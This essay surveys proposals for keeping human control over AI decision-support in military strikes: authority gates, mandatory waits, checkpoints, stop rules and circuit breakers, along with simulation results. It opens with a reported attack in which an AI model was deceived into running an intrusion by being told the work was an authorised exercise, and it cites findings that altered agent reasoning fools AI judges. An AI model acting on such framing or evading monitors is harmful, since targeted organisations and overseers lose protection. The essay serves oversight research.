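Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, described his design in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He begins with a cyberattack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise. Safeguards inside the model protect poorly against this, because an attacker who deceives the model can often bypass them too.

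Oktenli would therefore have a separate mechanism, or gate, grant permission to act, preferably with hardware that the AI doesn't control. In an AI-DSS, the gate could sit on the link that carries fire orders to an artillery unit. The model could recommend any strike, but the gate would pass on only orders that met its conditions. Before a serious action, the gate would hold the order for a limited time and cancel it if authorisation didn't arrive. The machine would also lose authority as the stakes rose or as trust in its inputs fell. It might reposition a drone on its own, but a strike that could do irreversible harm would need a person's explicit approval.

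Such a gate works best with rules that ordinary software can apply. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that compare an AI agent's proposed action with written rules just before the action takes effect. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses other software to do so. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and present commanders with options.) Such tools can easily enforce a rule such as "no fire order without an officer's code", but to enforce "attack only military objectives" the gate would have to determine what a building is used for. Using a second language model for that judgment would bring back the original weakness. The paper cites a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised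 AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

Oktenli, in *Military AI*, applies the same thinking to confidence scores. A score of 87% is almost meaningless outside the conditions for which testers validated the system, yet it looks the same on the screen. He proposes that the display show whether a case falls within those conditions, and that the machine's authority shrink automatically when it doesn't. The Air Force program with 90% confidence and 25% accuracy would have lost its authority under this rule, but only if someone had listed the sensor angle among the validated conditions.

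### One recommendation and four outcomes

Oktenli's design gives the operator four possible outcomes: act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. In an invented example, an AI-DSS watches a road that enemy rocket launchers use. The gate lets the software move drones by itself while the trust score is at least 0.6. A strike needs the duty officer's approval and a trust score of at least 0.8, and the gate waits up to ten minutes for both.

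| Minute | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software asks to send a drone for a closer look at a lorry, with trust at 0.85 | Act: the gate lets the drone go |
| 3 | The software labels the lorry a rocket launcher and recommends shelling it | Hand over: the duty officer receives the images and sources |
| 6 | The drone's reported position stops matching the radar, and trust falls to 0.5 | Hold: the gate blocks the order even if the officer approves |
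| 13 | Trust has recovered only to 0.7 | Abort: the gate cancels the order, and a strike would need a new recommendation |

If the positions had matched again by minute 9 and the officer had approved, the order would have gone out. The gate protected people near the lorry from badly aimed shells. If the software had mislabelled a fuel lorry but located it correctly, trust in the position data would have stayed high and the gate would not have protected the driver, so only the officer could have caught the error.

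When the gate averages its scores, strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of another. If the images and the intercepted call each score 0.95 and the position data 0.5, the average is 0.8 and the strike passes. A military gate could avoid this by setting a minimum for each kind of evidence as well as for the total, as *GATE-DT* (2026), a design for AI agents in online retail, does.

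Oktenli warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, but his design only partly deals with this. For example, the software might follow a driver, link him to a phone and find his house. Each step only collects data, so the gate allows it. The officer first sees the case when it is complete, with evidence selected by the software. An earlier handover, when the software first marks the driver as a suspect, would let a person question the case while it is still being built.

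### The default when time runs out

Oktenli made aborting the default because a system that continues unless somebody objects can finish an action before anyone has reviewed it. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on "action bias", the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. This bias is another reason to abort by default, since an officer who does nothing then stops the strike. But a countdown can also push the officer to approve, because that is the only way to keep the target. A command could allow one extension of the hold and check whether approvals made in the last few seconds contain more errors than the rest.

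One default can't suit every weapon, since inaction costs far more against a missile in flight than against a building.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a minimum wait of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Those drivers needed at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and their awareness kept improving until about seven seconds. She also cites combat studies in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification worse. But those delays made the information older, which is different from giving a person longer to think.

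Five seconds is very short for checking a target. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people who had ten seconds rejected fewer than half of the AI's planted errors. Viteznik presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders can raise. The wait requirement also doesn't specify what happens afterward, so a system that waited five seconds and then fired would comply. The wait would protect people better if combined with Oktenli's abort rule.

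### Stopping one strike or a whole system

In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose mandatory checkpoints, where a person must take part at defined thresholds. Their model also requires transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. They describe five levels of autonomy, ranging from the lowest, where a person interprets the machine's analysis and decides, to the highest, where people influence events only through limits they set beforehand. Risky decisions get more human involvement, while urgent ones can get more autonomy, with safeguards.

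Many decisions are both risky and urgent, and Annett and Giordano don't say which principle should prevail in those cases. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, urgency was a reason to let the machine act, but the risk to friendly aircraft was a reason to require a checkpoint. They also don't give values for their thresholds or say what the system should do by default if a reviewer doesn't respond, so a command would have to decide both.

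Checkpoints and Oktenli's gate apply to one decision at a time, whereas Hudson's stop rule would suspend a whole system in comparable missions. Suppose an outdated database has put 20 schools on a target list, and a check before each strike catches 12. Because each check covers only one strike, hitting one of the remaining eight schools would not halt the strikes on the others. A stop rule can't save the first of those eight, but it can save the other seven if evidence of the error arrives in time. Hudson notes that the Minab school had a public website with photographs of its pupils, so reviewers looking for the same error elsewhere would have had evidence to work with.

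A programme-level trigger can take effect before anyone is killed. Richard and colleagues suggest that the evidence behind a decision to field an AI agent should have expiry conditions, and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An agent that keeps a memory of past missions can change without a software update, so last year's tests may no longer show how it behaves. If the owner had to renew the approval every three months, a missed renewal could take the system out of use.

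*Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, proposes a treaty that would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker. The idea comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move too fast. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to drive a leading US share index down by more than 9% in minutes. If a measure of conflict escalation, such as the number of fronts or combatants, rose too fast, the breakers on both sides would pause or reduce attacks while surveillance continued. No neutral body controls both armies the way an exchange controls trading, so each side would have to trust that the other's breaker worked.

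### Santoro's case against last-minute override

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, makes the opposing case in another article for the Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one but know little else. Santoro disputes the usual view that a person on the spot should decide because the van's movements and surroundings need human judgment. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, designers can build them into a model. If they aren't, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

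Santoro thinks a situation that a model trained on extensive operational data cannot handle will probably be too much for a hurried soldier as well. This is his reply to the possible objection that combat is too varied for any training data to cover. He concludes that senior leaders should decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid harming civilians, rather than leave that choice to each operator. People in the field would watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks. Responsibility would extend to engineers and procurement officers, and military law would treat an honest mistake differently from negligence or intent.

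His argument is strongest when the person knows nothing that the system doesn't, a condition he states himself. It is much weaker when a soldier can telephone someone in the next village. The reply about new situations also overlooks that a soldier can be useful without identifying an unfamiliar van better than the model does. It may be enough to recognise that the situation is strange and wait, which a classifier with a fixed list of categories often fails to do.

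Santoro and Oktenli both want people to set the limits before the fighting starts and to be able to intervene, and neither thinks that a hurried approval amounts to control. They disagree about what should happen when nobody approves a serious strike in time. Oktenli's gate cancels the strike, whereas Santoro would let a well-designed system apply the balance that leaders have already chosen.

Santoro's monitors may not notice a failing system either. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people feedback on performance and an automated assistant whose reliability changed between tasks. Their trust hardly changed. Counting errors would be more dependable. Suppose 2% of a system's strikes normally hit the wrong target, and a command suspends the system after five such errors in 100 strikes. If the error rate is still 2%,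 the rule triggers a needless suspension about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 8%, the rule triggers a suspension about 91% of the time. But somebody must find out what each strike hit, and at an 8% error rate, about eight in every 100 strikes hit the wrong target.

### Enemies who provoke pauses

An enemy who knows what triggers a pause can try to cause one. *When Human in the Loop Isn't the Same as Human Control* raises the objection that rivals may exploit a command known to hesitate, and that a reputation for fast action can deter them. Drawing on Oktenli's work, the essay proposes keeping the machine's speed in sorting data and adding delay only before irreversible actions. This limits how much the pause slows the command, but an enemy would then know exactly which decisions to target.

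Delaying the return of authority can make a system more vulnerable to brief interference. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a design for a small test rover that loses authority when trust falls below 0.6 and regains it only above 0.8, after a minimum time. The gap between the thresholds stops the rover from switching back and forth when trust hovers around one value. But if an enemy jammed a weapon's sensors for ten seconds in every five minutes, and trust took three minutes to recover, the weapon would have reduced authority for 63% of the time, even though the jamming was active for only 3%.

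Enemies could also attack the reviewers' queue. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that small changes to inputs can make a system send cases to the wrong expert or overload one expert. They also developed a training method that resisted these attacks in tests on standard civilian datasets. A command could reduce the damage by ranking alerts. Oktenli argues in an article for The Cove, an Australian Army website, that staff should rank them by their consequences for the mission and not just by how unusual the data look. A hundred decoys on an empty road would then delay fewer important reviews.

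Triggers that protect civilians can also be abused. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols used on humanitarian sites. An enemy might paint such a symbol on an ammunition lorry. That would be unlawful, but it would still be right to pause until someone had checked, because a vehicle with that symbol might be an ambulance.

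Other proposals have the same weakness. An enemy could set off Hudson's stop rule by faking a massacre. Brown and his co-authors admit that an aggressor might seize its objectives while staying below the circuit breaker's threshold. Santoro's approach gives an enemy no pause to provoke, but the enemy can still learn its fixed rules. If the model classifies white vans as suspicious, fighters can drive blue ones and leave the white vans to civilians.

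### Defence against incoming fire

Oktenli makes no exception for incoming fire. If his gate controlled an air-defence battery and nobody approved a launch in time, an incoming missile would get through. Annett and Giordano would allow more autonomy in such cases, and Viteznik would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, some of which must react in milliseconds. Brown and his co-authors accept that a circuit breaker might cause short-term defeats for the defender in exchange for a lower risk of a wider war.

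The exemption for incoming weapons has a serious flaw, because the system itself usually classifies what is incoming. A rule that waived the wait for missiles would have waived it in both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, because the computer reported a missile each time. Viteznik uses the Tornado shootdown to show how quickly human control can break down, and says the operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute, which would leave more time for a short check.

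A safer exemption would depend on facts that don't depend on the classification. A short-range system that protects one vehicle puts few aircraft at risk, so it could fire automatically. A battery that can hit an airliner many miles away could need a second radar's confirmation before it skips the wait. With that requirement, people would die if the second radar were down during a real attack, so the commander would also need a rule for that case.

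### Commanders who loosen the settings

A gate outside the model keeps the AI from changing its own permissions, but a commander who wants more targets may be able to change them. The reported lowering of Lavender's cut-off required no hacking or deception. If a commander could reduce the required trust score from 0.8 to 0.6, Oktenli's hardware would enforce the lower score just as strictly. Operational commanders can grant waivers from Viteznik's five-second minimum, and these could become routine in a busy week.

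Santoro's proposal works best as a check on commanders in the field. If national leaders set the balance between missed threats and civilian harm, a local commander has no right to change it during a battle. The proposal gives no protection if the leaders themselves want more strikes. The logs that Annett and Giordano recommend would show who loosened a setting and when, but only after the attack. A command could also make thresholds easy to tighten and hard to loosen, for example by requiring a second headquarters to approve any loosening and delaying it for a day.

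Hudson's rule would come from Congress, so a commander could not simply set it aside. But the Pentagon would probably decide in practice which missions are "comparable". After a strike on a school, it might suspend the software only for attacks on schools. That would have little effect, because no planner knowingly proposes such an attack. The law would need to define comparable missions by how the error arose, not by the kind of building hit.

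### Reviewers who approve by habit

Oktenli acknowledges that a person who defers to a confidence score may approve a recommendation without judging it. His proposal to make the system abort by default doesn't prevent this, because the default takes effect only when the officer doesn't approve. Mandatory checkpoints don't prevent it either, because they guarantee that a person takes part but not that the person examines the target.

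Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations and why. The reasons matter because approvals can rise either because a system has improved or because staff have stopped checking. An officer who approves 98 of 100 strikes may have caught the only two errors or may have rejected two at random. Planting errors among the recommendations would help to show which. The essay on human control suggests that the system should prompt reviewers to say what would change their assessment, much as a reflection machine would.

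Programme-level rules depend less on the reviewer's attention. Hudson's stop rule relies on evidence from the ground, so it can work even if everyone in the command post approved the strike without reviewing it. Santoro does not require approval, which avoids habitual approval, but his monitors could become just as inattentive as reviewers who approve by habit.

### Simulations and trials

Santoro, Hudson, Viteznik, and Annett and Giordano present arguments and report no trials of their own. Oktenli has gone further. His technical report *HMAA* (2026) describes software that calculates a machine's authority from the operator's quality, confidence in the context, the threat and trust in the sensors. In an abstract submitted to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, gives a short form of the calculation:

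authority = base × gate × damping × trust

Authority is the product of four factors: a base value, a gate that depends on the level of trust, a damping factor that depends on how trust is changing, and trust itself. With a base of 0.9, a gate of 1, damping of 0.8 and trust of 0.7, authority is 0.50. Because the factors are multiplied, one very low factor makes authority low. Authority then determines which of four levels applies: full autonomy, half speed, quarter speed or motors off.

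In 350 simulated runs with faulty or deceptive sensor data, this system took unsafe actions 3.4% of the time, compared with 42.3% for a simple on-off threshold and 18.7% for an older method of switching to a backup controller. These figures provide little evidence about wrongful attacks. For the physical trial he proposes, Oktenli defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the machine's current level of authority, so driving a rover slowly towards the wrong object would not count as unsafe.

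The proposed trial would test a $484 rover in 75 runs. It would count as a success even if the unsafe rate were about 10%, three times the rate in simulation. The abstract describes the rover as operational, but the project's page, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, lists assembly as under way and physical testing as still to come.

A second simulation, in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025), is closer to targeting. It modelled an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, where the attack could also cut hospital data links. In the model, the AI's authority rises with trust and shared understanding and falls with uncertainty. For the first half-hour, the expected military advantage slightly outweighed the expected civilian harm. Trust then collapsed, the AI abruptly lost its authority, and the expected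 harm became greater than the advantage. The advantage outweighed the harm for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have had to delay, abort or start again.

The abrupt loss results partly from the numbers chosen for the model. The change in the AI's authority is 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty. With uncertainty at 0.35, authority keeps rising until trust and shared understanding have both fallen to about 0.1, so the AI starts to lose authority very late. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so reducing that authority lowers the military advantage score whatever the merits of the strike. Maathuis and Cools show how a handover could go wrong, but their simulation involved no officers and no real intelligence.

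Researchers are also trying to measure the operator's trust directly. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* describes an attempt to estimate people's trust from their brain activity as they worked with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite images. Such estimates could one day trigger a slower review when an officer trusts the machine too much. They would need to be very reliable, since a false reading could take a decision away from an officer who was judging well.

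Sudden transfers from human to machine can also cause problems. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* considers aircraft that take over when they infer that the pilot is overloaded. An abrupt takeover could startle the pilot and make them less willing to rely on the system later, but a long confirmation step would be useless if the pilot had passed out. The paper recommends separate rules for each situation and training in how they work. In a command post, that would mean officers practising taking over a case from the machine, including how much time they have to respond and what happens if they don't.
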